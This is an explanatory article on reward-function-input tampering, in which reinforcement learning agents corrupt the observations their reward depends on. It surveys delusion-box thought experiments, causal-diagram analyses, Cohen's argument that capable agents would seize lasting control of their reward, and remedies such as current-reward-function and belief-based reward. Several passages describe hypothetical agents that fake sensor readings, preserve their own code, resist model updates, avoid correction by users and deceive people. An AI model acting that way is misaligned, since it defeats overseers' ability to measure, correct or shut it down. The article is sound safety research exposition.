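# Reward-function-input tampering: agents that corrupt the observations their reward depends on

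## How an agent can deceive its own reward function

Reward-function-input tampering, or input tampering, is a failure in which a reinforcement learning agent raises its reward by corrupting the information its reward function uses, instead of doing its task. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) described the problem with a thought experiment about an agent that can alter its own observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its current name and analysed it with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what an agent's decisions can affect. Both papers were motivated by the concern that an agent that gets better at maximising reward will also get better at finding unintended ways to raise it.

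Everitt and colleagues use a self-driving car as one of their hypothetical cases. The agent is the program that drives the car. At each time step, it receives an observation, such as a GPS reading, and chooses an action, such as turning the wheel. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from its past observations and actions. A second program, the reward function, turns information about the world into a number, such as 1 if the car is at its destination and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total of these numbers.

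The reward function can determine the car's location only from the GPS reading. The reward therefore depends on the whole reward process, which includes the GPS receiver, the reward function and any mechanism the manufacturer can use to revise that function. Suppose the car discovers a bug in the receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination. It stops driving, and the reward function, which still runs exactly as written, returns 1 at every step while the passenger is miles from home.

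### What counts as input tampering

A reward function assumes a relationship between what it observes and the facts that matter for the task. Some variation in that relationship is harmless. If a robot's reward function uses the robot's camera, for example, the relationship changes every time the robot turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relationship beyond its intended range of variation. Because this definition depends on the designer's intentions, two engineers with different intentions could classify the same act differently.

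The phrase "facts that matter for the task" is also important. If an agent tapes a photograph over its camera lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the photograph changes how the image relates to the things the designer cares about.

Reward function tampering looks similar from outside to input tampering, but the agent changes the reward function itself, its output, or the feedback that trains it. The car would do this if it forged a software update that made the function return 1 everywhere. Everitt and colleagues mention a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

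The other related problem is gaming a badly specified reward, where the sensors are accurate and the code is untouched. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and finds that driving in circles is optimal. The designer rewarded the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a special variety of gaming, in which the agent gets reward by giving the reward function false input. The difference is whether the agent altered the link between the facts and the input.

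The wider literature uses these terms less consistently. "Wireheading", a term borrowed from experiments with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, sometimes means reward function tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, and counts it as a subset of "reward hacking". The same paper gives a practical reason to keep the categories apart, which is that they need different remedies. A badly specified reward needs a better specification. That would not fix interference with the measurement, just as a more careful definition of "arrived" would not help a car with a broken GPS receiver. Interference calls for an agent that does not control its reward signal and cannot come to control it.

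Real-world examples are partly a matter of interpretation. Everitt and colleagues count virtual reality headsets as one, since people build them partly to fool their own sense of being somewhere interesting. They also cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to produce more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, they already tamper with their reward process.

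### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau made tampering a formal possibility in their model of the environment. Ordinarily, an environment takes in the agent's action and returns an observation. They divide it into an inner environment, which represents the world, and a delusion box between that world and the agent. The box applies a function d that maps observations to observations, so when the inner environment outputs oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ). The agent writes d itself, because each of its actions is a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d is a program for the box to run at that step and aᵉ is an ordinary action in the world. At the start, d is the identity function, so observations pass through unchanged.

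The four agents in the thought experiment are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. Each agent considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each environment by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected future utility. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. They are deliberately too powerful for any computer to run, because the thought experiment is meant to show what behaviour each goal leads to when nothing limits the agent's intelligence.

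The reward-seeking agent's utility is a reward signal between 0 and 1 that it receives as part of each observation. With a delusion box, it can replace this signal with a constant 1. Whether it should do so depends on P(DB), the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄, the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone.

Using the box yields 1 if the box exists, and at worst nothing if it does not, so it is worth at least P(DB). Leaving the box alone yields r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so it is worth at most

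P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄).

The agent will use the box, at the latest, once the lower bound on using it exceeds the upper bound on abstaining:

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄), which rearranges to P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns half the maximum reward, r̄ = 0.5 and the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3. An agent that expects 0.9 from honest work needs to be about 91 per cent sure, and one that expects 0 needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. Both bounds are biased against the box, so the agent may well switch at a lower level of confidence.

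The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when it reaches its goal, and that utility halves with each step of delay. It judges success from its observations alone. If a forged sequence of n observations would meet its criterion for success, and actually reaching the goal takes l steps, the agent uses the delusion box by the time P(DB) exceeds 2^(n − l). If one forged reading could replace an eleven-step drive, the threshold is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

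These two agents cheat in different places. The reward-seeking agent overwrites the finished reward signal and can let everything else through, so it still sees the world. In later terminology, changing the reward function's output is called reward function tampering. The goal-seeking agent computes its utility from observations, with no separate signal to overwrite, so it has to falsify the observations and can no longer see the world accurately. This is much closer to the example of the car with the GPS bug.

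Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has somewhat less incentive to tamper with observations it shares with its reward function, because it may need the information in them. This restraint disappears if the reward function has its own sensor, because the agent can corrupt that sensor without affecting its own observations. The restraint is also weak when the agent has little left to do, as with a parked car that does not need to know where it is.

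The prediction-seeking agent, which earns a point each time it correctly predicts its next input, also ends up using the box. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that the environment contains a box than it would learning everything else about the environment. It can then program the box to produce a perfectly predictable sequence and stop making mistakes, but it no longer observes the real environment.

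Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists using the box. Its utility grows as it rules out candidate environments, and it learns nothing new about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself. However, the argument covers an optimal variant that already knows the true environment, and concludes only that this variant will not *consistently* use the box. The learning version is only expected to behave similarly. The agent also has no task beyond finding things out, so it is of little use for work such as driving a car. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed keeping the task and defining utility over the agent's model of the world.

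All four agents so far are immortal, so they risk nothing by using the box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They examine a special case in which the reward-seeking agent either keeps its program or turns into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output zero. The box guarantees maximum reward for as long as the original program runs, so the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code. The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict, because it needs real information to stay safe and false information to reach its goal. It might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding or eliminating threats, and then delude itself.

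Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, which limits how much weight the results can bear. A learning agent also does not know at the outset that part of its action programs a box, and the paper assumes, without showing, that the agent has already explored enough to make P(DB) as high as the argument needs.

### How an agent might find out

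Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examined that step in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the reasoning by imagining a magic box whose screen shows how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The number is assumed to be right, which removes the problem of specifying the reward. A camera films the screen, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward.

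From the agent's perspective, reward could equal the number on the screen (Cohen calls this the distal model) or the number the camera picks up (the proximal model). As long as nothing has come between the camera and the screen, both models explain every past reward equally well. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then match the number on the paper. An agent that runs this test learns to maximise the camera's reading, regardless of the state of the world.

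Why would it run the test? Cohen relies on four assumptions.

- A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person does. Cohen pictures an agent that meets a series of new video games and plays each fifty times. To do well it has to spend the early rounds working out what earns points.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands the value of information. This need not be true, and Cohen has himself designed an agent for which it fails, but he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that plan this way.
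- It has no overwhelming prior bias towards the screen explanation. A chess program probably would have one, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess. An agent that must model cameras and computers for its work anyway gets the camera explanation almost for free.
- The experiment is cheap. For an agent that cares only about its next five rewards it may not be, since a test would use up much of the time that counts.

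Tampering becomes catastrophic under two further assumptions: that a rich enough set of actions probably contains some way to seize lasting control of the reward, and that a much more capable agent would probably beat humans in a contest over it. Cohen's agent seeks lasting control because minor tampering would get it switched off, and because a slightly higher chance of keeping maximal reward for the next million years is always worth more effort. By the same logic, Cohen doubts that a long-term planner too weak to win would tamper visibly at all. In a later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell conclude that sufficiently capable learners would likely see an incentive to intervene in the protocol that sets their reward, provided that their actions make this possible and several other assumptions hold.

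One of the Hear This Idea hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this would require another signal, such as a button. The agent could then amend the camera explanation so that reward is what the camera reads whenever nobody is pressing the button. This makes the explanation more complicated, and enough complications might eventually make the agent disregard it. Cohen thought the idea deserved research but did not claim that it works.

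The main published objection is that agents do not pursue reward in the first place. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. On his account, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network during training. Reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led the agent to recognise trash and go after it. The resulting agent seeks trash and may have no interest in a sensor that reports on trash.

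In his reply, Cohen returns to the video games. An agent that has to learn as it plays what counts as success must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation, whatever it is called. For narrow tasks, he thinks the dispute is only about wording, because "it wants to win at chess" and "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. He adds that it would take tremendous evidence to show that a system could accumulate reward far better than any human without trying to.

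The games show that a versatile agent must learn from its score. They are weaker evidence of what it will do when score and success differ, because the two coincide in every ordinary game. A player can study the scoreboard closely without wanting to hack it. Whether the trained agent tampers depends on which explanation of its past rewards it acts on, which is the subject of Cohen's third assumption, about prior bias. Turner's essay gives a reason to doubt that assumption even outside chess, though it does not refute it.

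More recent versions of the argument also assume that the agent is trying to maximise reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls reward tampering a uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. It adds that the prospect of tampering later would give such an agent reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people now. Turner could accept this and still deny that training produces such agents.

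## The causal diagram of the problem, and two simple remedies

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse what a reward-maximising agent would want to do to its sensors. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question. They study incentives because an incentive indicates what an agent will tend to do as it becomes more capable, although a real agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its training data and chance. Most of their diagrams describe both the world and the agent's beliefs about it. This assumes that the agent has worked out the general structure of its environment, including that it can tamper. Cohen's story of the camera and the magic box is one account of how an agent might work this out.

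### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Round chance nodes represent events, such as the car's position or the GPS receiver's output. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Diamond-shaped utility nodes represent what the agent maximises, here the reward at each time step.

A solid arrow into a chance node or a utility node represents causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. The agent's policy can use only this information. If no arrow runs from the car's true location to its steering, the car has to steer by something else that is linked to the steering, such as the GPS reading.

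Two rules connect the diagram to the agent's incentives. The path rule is that an effect can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The agent cannot influence an effect that has no path from a decision, and it gains nothing by influencing one that has no path to a reward.

Under the information rule, if an effect reaches the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The distinction between this incentive and an incentive for direct control comes from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). In the paper's fitness tracker example, the agent has reason to improve the step count and the tracker's firmware to get better information, and to control physical activity directly.

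### Why a path proves only that tampering is possible

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states the path rule precisely and proves it for diagrams with a single decision. Under its definition, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, the agent's influence on X affects its expected reward. The test is whether the expected reward changes when X is set to the value it would have had under a different decision, while the agent's actual decision stays fixed.

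Suppose the car makes one choice, to drive or to exploit the GPS bug, and gets a reward of 1 if the receiver places it at the destination. Driving works 90 per cent of the time and the bug works every time, so exploiting the bug is optimal. Now suppose the car stays parked at home, but the receiver is in the condition it would have been in if the car had driven, which is working order. The reward drops from 1 to 0. The reward therefore depends on the car's influence on the receiver, so the car has an incentive to tamper with it.

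If driving also works every time, then driving is optimal too. Switching the receiver to its buggy condition makes no difference to a car that drives, because the receiver reports the destination either way. One optimal policy now gets full reward without the bug, so by this definition the incentive is gone. The diagram's arrows are the same in both cases, and only the success rate of driving has changed.

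A causal diagram can rule out an instrumental goal to influence X, but it cannot prove that one exists. If no path runs from a decision through X to a reward, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. If there is a path, some choice of numbers produces it, but the numbers in a particular case may not. Everitt and colleagues therefore write that an agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. In the parallel case of reward function tampering, they note that an agent has nothing to gain if its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

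The proof covers one decision, while an agent that tampers usually makes many. Choosing a whole policy can count as a single decision, though, which makes this limitation less serious.

An agent with no instrumental goal of corrupting its observations can still corrupt them by accident. A car with no incentive to corrupt its GPS receiver might still scrape off the antenna in a low garage. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which formally defines intention, shows that intention and instrumental control incentives share the same graphical criteria. A missing path in the diagram therefore rules out only deliberate tampering.

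### The model with modifiable inputs

The model of input tampering starts from a standard problem in which the agent sees only part of the world's state. The state Sₜ and the agent's action Aₜ at step t together determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent and the reward function both receive an observation Oₜ rather than the full state, and the reward function computes the reward Rₜ from that observation.

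In the standard problem, the rule that turns states into observations is fixed. Everitt and colleagues make it a variable:

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

Here Θᴼₜ describes the condition of the sensor, such as whether the GPS bug is active. The agent's action at one step can change this condition at the next, and the agent tampers if it pushes Θᴼ outside the range that the designer intended. Its first action can now affect the next reward by two routes:

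A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

The car uses the route through S₂ when it drives to the destination, and the route through Θᴼ₂ when it exploits the bug. By the path rule, changing the sensor can be an instrumental goal. The information rule does not limit this goal to getting better information, because the route reaches the reward without passing through a later action. This is the paper's Claim 6, that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the input to its reward function.

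The model works only if it divides the world correctly between S and Θᴼ. If O were a function of the entire state of the world, a picture placed over the camera lens would be part of that state, and the function O would not change. The picture would then affect reward through the same causal path as doing the task properly, so the diagram would not show any tampering.

For this reason, Θᴼ describes how the observation relates to the task-relevant features of the state, such as where the real diamonds are in the example below. Everitt and colleagues define this relation, "somewhat loosely", by how the input would change if someone had changed one of those features a moment earlier. Moving a diamond in front of an uncovered lens changes the image, but it has no effect when a picture covers the lens, so adding the picture counts as a change to Θᴼ. The diagram therefore depends on the designer's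 intentions, because someone has to decide which features matter before drawing it.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper illustrates the model with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The agent's task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, and it can see only four tiles, above and to the right of its position. The reward function has the same view and bases the reward on the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area.

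Two special tiles allow tampering. Each visit to one of them adds a fake diamond to the agent's view of a nearby tile, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them vanish. It can therefore display at most four fake diamonds, one for each visible tile.

How much the agent gains by tampering depends on the size of the goal area. Suppose the area is two tiles by two, as in the main level of a related grid in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a published suite of test environments. The honest policy is to take one step up and one step right, which pushes the grid's only diamond into the goal area, and then stop. The agent then earns 1 per step. The tampering policy is to collect four fake diamonds and then walk to where the goal area fills the view. This takes about twelve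 moves on the grid as drawn, and the agent then earns 4 per step.

In an episode of m steps, the honest policy earns m − 2 and the tampering policy earns 4(m − 12). Tampering pays more once m exceeds 46/3, which means from 16 steps onwards. Over 100 steps, the maximum episode length in DeepMind's suite, the difference is large:

| Policy | Real diamonds needed in the goal area | Diamonds the reward function sees | Total reward over 100 steps |
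|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Tampering | 0 | 4 | 352 |

If the goal area had only two tiles, the tampering policy would earn 176, which is still well ahead. But in a five-step episode, the agent would have no time to profit from tampering, even though the diagram would have the same arrows.

When the agent and its reward function share a sensor, tampering also blinds the agent, because the fake observations cover everything it can see. This discourages tampering. The diagram represents this restraint as an information link from each observation to the agent's next action, which affects later rewards. The input from a separate reward sensor has no such link.

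The restraint is weak here, because nothing on this grid moves unless the agent pushes it. An agent that knows the layout can cover its lens and walk to the goal area from memory. The diagram alone does not show which incentive is stronger, a limitation of their graphical results that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives*.

### Judging the future with the current sensor

If an incentive needs a causal path, a designer can remove the incentive by removing the path. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, and the opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate opinions. The proposed fix is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a separate model trained on users' original preferences. Changing a user's opinions then has no effect on the reward.

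Reward function tampering has a similar remedy, called current-reward-function optimisation. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007 on Gödel machines, which are agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. A standard agent plans for the rewards it will actually receive, and whatever reward function is installed at the time will compute them. Schmidhuber's agent predicts future states and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. If k is the present step and Θᴿ represents the reward function, the agent maximises

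Σ R(Sₜ; Θᴿₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ).

A car that plans this way gains nothing directly from forging a software update, because the forged reward function does not score any part of the plan.

In a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, two tiles control whether rocks and diamonds each earn +1 or −1. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the agent gets the corrected function if it passes the user. A standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

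An agent that uses its current reward function may pursue one objective now and a different one after a correction, a problem known as time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent plans for such changes. It foresees that meeting the user would make its later self stop gathering rocks, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

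These results depend on easily overlooked assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The same idea seems to carry over to sensors. The agent would predict future states and score them as its present sensor would show them, maximising Σ R(O(Sₜ; Θᴼₖ)), which removes the path to reward through Θᴼ₂. A car considering the GPS bug would predict that it will still be parked at home, work out what its receiver, working as it does now, would report from there, and expect no reward.

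In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues explain that the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, so the designer can simply give it to the agent. The practical obstacle is that the designer has no such function for how the world produces a camera image, because that relation is usually very complex and outside the designer's control.

The 2021 version adds that a reward function takes a string of bits as its input, so anyone with access to the function can run it on as many made-up images as they like. But the observation function takes a state of the world. To find out what the camera would show if the car were at its destination, someone has to drive it there or build a very good simulation. An agent could learn to approximate the observation function, but its reward would then depend on its own model of the world, as in belief-based reward.

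### Rewarding the whole history

History-based reward leaves the sensor unchanged but gives the reward function the whole record of the agent's actions and observations. On the grid, this record includes the four visits to the fake-diamond tile, so the function can withhold reward from an agent that made them.

The reward function has to use the record, including the actions, to tell forged successes from real ones. Access to the record is not enough. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also judged its success from a sequence of observations, and it still used the delusion box.

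Claim 7 of the paper is that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A policy is deterministic if the same history always leads to the same action. At every step, the record shows what the agent had seen and done so far, so the reward function can work out what the policy would have done next and compare this with the agent's actual move. The function gives a reward of 1 as long as every move matches, and 0 forever after the first mismatch. The agent can get full reward only by following the policy, which performs the task. On the grid, this function rewards stepping up, stepping right and stopping. The agent can still collect fake diamonds, but it gets no reward after its first detour to do so.

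The argument applies a more general one from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposes learning reward functions from users' feedback. The paper points out that if at least one history counts as aligned behaviour, some reward function makes aligned behaviour optimal.

The condition that a reliable policy exists is weak, but it can fail. In an unpredictable or unfamiliar environment, the agent's observations must contain some information about the task. If a diamond could start anywhere and the agent could never see it, no policy would reliably deliver it. The argument also assumes that the record is accurate and that the reward function stays in place. If the agent installs a new reward function, the old one no longer determines its reward, so history-based reward would also need a defence such as current-reward-function optimisation.

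The larger problem is that this reward function is almost useless. To write it, the designer must already have a policy that performs the task, and training would only reproduce that policy. Everitt and colleagues concede that implementing the policy directly would typically be easier. Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A designer who checks every move against a known solution gives up that advantage.

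A more useful function would detect when the task is complete and leave the agent to find an efficient way to do it. Everitt and colleagues say this can be hard when the agent can influence how the input relates to the facts. They see promising progress in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a 2020 paper by Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt.

On the grid, such a function is easy to write because the designer knows where the tampering tiles are. It could reward any history in which a diamond appears in the goal area and the agent has never stepped on a tampering tile. To write one for the car, the designer would have to know about the GPS bug in advance, and could then fix the bug instead.

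## Basing reward on what the agent believes

A car that exploits the GPS bug still correctly believes it is parked at home, since it could hardly have planned the trick otherwise. If its reward depended on that belief instead of the receiver, the trick would earn it nothing, even if the designer had never found the bug. Hibbard (2012) proposed such an agent in *Model-based Utility Functions*. It learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from that model.

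### An agent that leaves its delusion box off

Hibbard's first example is a world of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r copies the previous value of s, and v copies the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped.

The agent sees s and v but never r, and its task is to guess r. Each correct guess has a utility of 1 and each wrong one 0. The agent also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses.

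The designer cannot name r in the utility function, because at the start the agent has no model and therefore no r. Hibbard instead describes the target as the environment variable that the agent does not observe. During a training period, the agent searches for the shortest set of rules that fits its history. Two patterns in that history help it find the right one. The readings mostly run through a fixed cycle of seven steps, which two true-or-false variables cannot produce on their own. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the readings usually resume at the point the cycle would have reached without the interruption, which shows that the cycle continued behind the box.

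After training, guessing "true" has an expected utility of P(r = true | history), and guessing "false" has an expected utility of P(r = false | history). The agent does best when one of these is close to 1. The agent models forged readings as the result of its own settings, so they carry no information about r and cannot push either probability toward 1. While the box is on, the agent also misses the real readings, which do carry information about r, so it leaves the box off.

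Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the agent's accuracy as 99 per cent with the box off and 50 per cent with it on. Under the rules, accuracy with the box off is slightly higher than 99 per cent, because r is an exact copy of an s the agent has just seen. After one step with the box on, accuracy falls to 99 per cent, and after a hundred such steps the agent is right only about two times in three.

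Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from two examples and proves nothing about a broad class of agents. In the other example, the agent has to predict a variable that it can see, and it is right 87.5 per cent of the time with the box off and 50 per cent with it on. In both examples the agent only guesses, and its guesses don't affect the world. An agent with a practical task may need to see much less than one that has to guess. The agent on the rocks-and-diamonds grid, for example, can walk to the goal area from memory.

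Hibbard points out that an agent with an accurate model also has no need to look in a deterministic world, because it can predict everything. Such an agent has no reason to keep the box off, but it has no reason to switch it on either, because forged readings still do not change r. This last point is the one that matters for input tampering, and it holds even when the world is predictable.

A more serious limitation is that the designer has to specify something in a model the agent has not built yet. "The variable the agent does not observe" identifies r only because exactly one variable fits that description. Hibbard's more realistic example is a utility of 1 whenever a certain John Smith is healthy. The agent then has to find John Smith and his health in the model it built. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist but does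 not discuss them.

### From predicted states to belief states

Everitt and colleagues developed the idea differently in the two versions of their paper. In the 2019 version, the agent infers the present state of the world from its history and simulates future states under each policy it might follow. It then adds up R(Sₖ), the reward for each simulated state, whereas a standard agent would add up R(Oₖ), the reward for each simulated observation. If a car simulates the GPS trick this way, it is still parked at home in every simulated future state. Claim 12 of that version is that such agents have no incentive to tamper with their reward function's input.

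According to Claim 11, basing reward on beliefs does not lead any agent in the paper to tamper with those beliefs, the way a person would by plugging into the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine in order to believe that the world is perfect. An agent picks its action using its current beliefs about the future. The action can corrupt only the beliefs of its later self, and those do not enter the sum.

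The supporting diagram has a node for the agent's memory. Memory affects later reward only through the agent's own next action, so by the information rule the agent has reason only to keep its memory informative. Everitt and colleagues say that this argument covers many types of belief tampering but not all. They explain in a footnote that an agent would want to deceive itself if it predicted its own future mental states instead of future states of the world and were rewarded for what it will then believe.

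The 2021 version seems to do this, since it computes reward from belief states, R(Bₜ; Θᴿ). The safeguard is the choice of model that produces the beliefs. An agent planning at step k uses the belief states that its current predictive model, Θᴾᴹₖ, would form from the future actions and observations, rather than those that a later, modified version of the agent would form.

Whether a belief state is a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network, the reward function receives only numbers. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that encodes 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). Another model might encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second and kept its reward function, it would start to pursue the opposite goal, even though the world had not changed.

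A TI-considering agent foresees this. By Claim 8, it may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, unless it can ensure that the reward function changes to match. It could therefore resist training that would make the model more accurate. Hibbard describes a similar conflict in his book. An agent's utility function should improve as its model improves, but the agent may calculate that blocking the update would better serve its current utility function.

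A TI-ignoring agent ignores such changes when it plans. It has no instrumental goal to influence the model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions (Claim 9). But it also has no reason to keep the encoding stable, so the designer has to notice if routine retraining swaps the two numbers.

### One diamond, one camera

A small example shows when the two versions agree. It comes from neither version of the paper, and the numbers are made up for illustration. An agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to there being a diamond in the goal area. Its camera is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not a diamond is there. By Bayes' rule, an honest sighting raises the agent's belief to

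(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83.

If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over the lens, it will see a diamond whether or not one is really there. It knows this, so it doesn't treat the sighting as evidence, and its belief that there is a diamond stays at 0.2.

An honest look can also disappoint. The agent has a 0.77 chance of seeing no diamond, which would lower its belief to 0.01/0.77, or about 0.013. Its average belief after looking is therefore

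0.23 × (0.19/0.23) + 0.77 × (0.01/0.77) = 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.2,

which is where it started. This holds for any agent that updates by Bayes' rule and has an accurate model. If it expected the evidence to raise its belief on average, it should already have raised it.

So if the reward equals the agent's belief, or is any linear function of it, neither looking nor faking brings an expected gain. The agent has to put a diamond in the goal area. Rewarding predicted states gives the same result, because the expected reward is again the probability that a diamond is there. The two versions come apart when the reward is not linear in belief. The table shows the expected reward for one step, where the most the agent can get is 1:

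| What the agent does | Reward for a diamond on camera | Reward for the predicted state, or equal to belief | Reward if belief exceeds 0.8 | Reward if belief exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Looks honestly | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Fakes a sighting | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the agent has a reason to look, and faking earns nothing. Everitt and colleagues recommend this kind of reward, which the agent gets only when it is clear that the task is complete. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent's belief is already strong enough for full reward, and the agent would probably lose that reward if it looked honestly. If the camera ran all the time, the agent would have a reason to cover the lens. Claim 9 does not rule this out, because it concerns the predictive model, not the sensor.

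The versions also create different incentives when beliefs do not follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent's neural network responds to a picture of a diamond much as it responds to a real one, even with the taping in its record. Faking would then raise the belief state to 0.83, and a reward equal to belief would rise too. An agent that adds up rewards for simulated states would gain nothing from faking, as long as its simulation does not contain a diamond where there is only a picture.

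### What the reward function has to recognise

Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based reward solves input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the task is complete. The belief state must first contain the information needed for that inference. Because it summarises the agent's history, it cannot contain information that the history lacks. Training a model to predict observations also gives it no incentive to track a fact that no future observation could reveal. The grid meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can clear its view again after faking diamonds. To predict what the agent would then see, the model has to track the real diamonds underneath the fake ones.

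The reward function must then identify the real diamonds in the model. According to the 2019 version, an agent is likely to represent the condition of its sensors along with everything else, perhaps with no clear boundary between them. A reward function that tracks "diamonds in view" instead of "diamonds in the goal area" would bring back the original problem.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) plays down the need for an accurate model. He argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than self-delusion. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself in the head. This is a fair answer to worries about the model's accuracy, but a reward function can also extract the wrong information from an entirely accurate model.

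Even a correct reading of the agent's model may stop being correct, because the model changes as the agent learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses this problem. If a designer defines a goal in terms of the movement of atoms and the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that clearly corresponds to an atom.

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that the corridor has five. His method searches for the translation between the two models that lets each best reproduce the other's predictions. The new right end translates to the old right end, so the agent keeps its goal. The new middle position translates to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half.

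Other goals would have become less clear. For example, an agent that wanted to stand in the second position from the left would get about half the utility for standing in the new middle position. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He also notes that a goal defined by observations would avoid the problem, since the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. He rejects this option because the agent may manipulate those observations.

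The agent's planner can also exploit errors in its world model. As David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2018, planners often find policies that the model wrongly predicts will do well. Everitt and colleagues argue that this does not contradict their claims, which treat the planner and the model as a single agent. If the planner alone is the agent, the model is part of its environment, and the planner may well have an incentive to exploit its errors. Everitt and colleagues expect the results to be fairly benign, because an agent that plans with a faulty model usually achieves little. This is plausible for errors about how the world works. It is less reassuring if the model's only error is counting pictures as diamonds, because the agent could then make pictures very competently.

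### Eliciting latent knowledge

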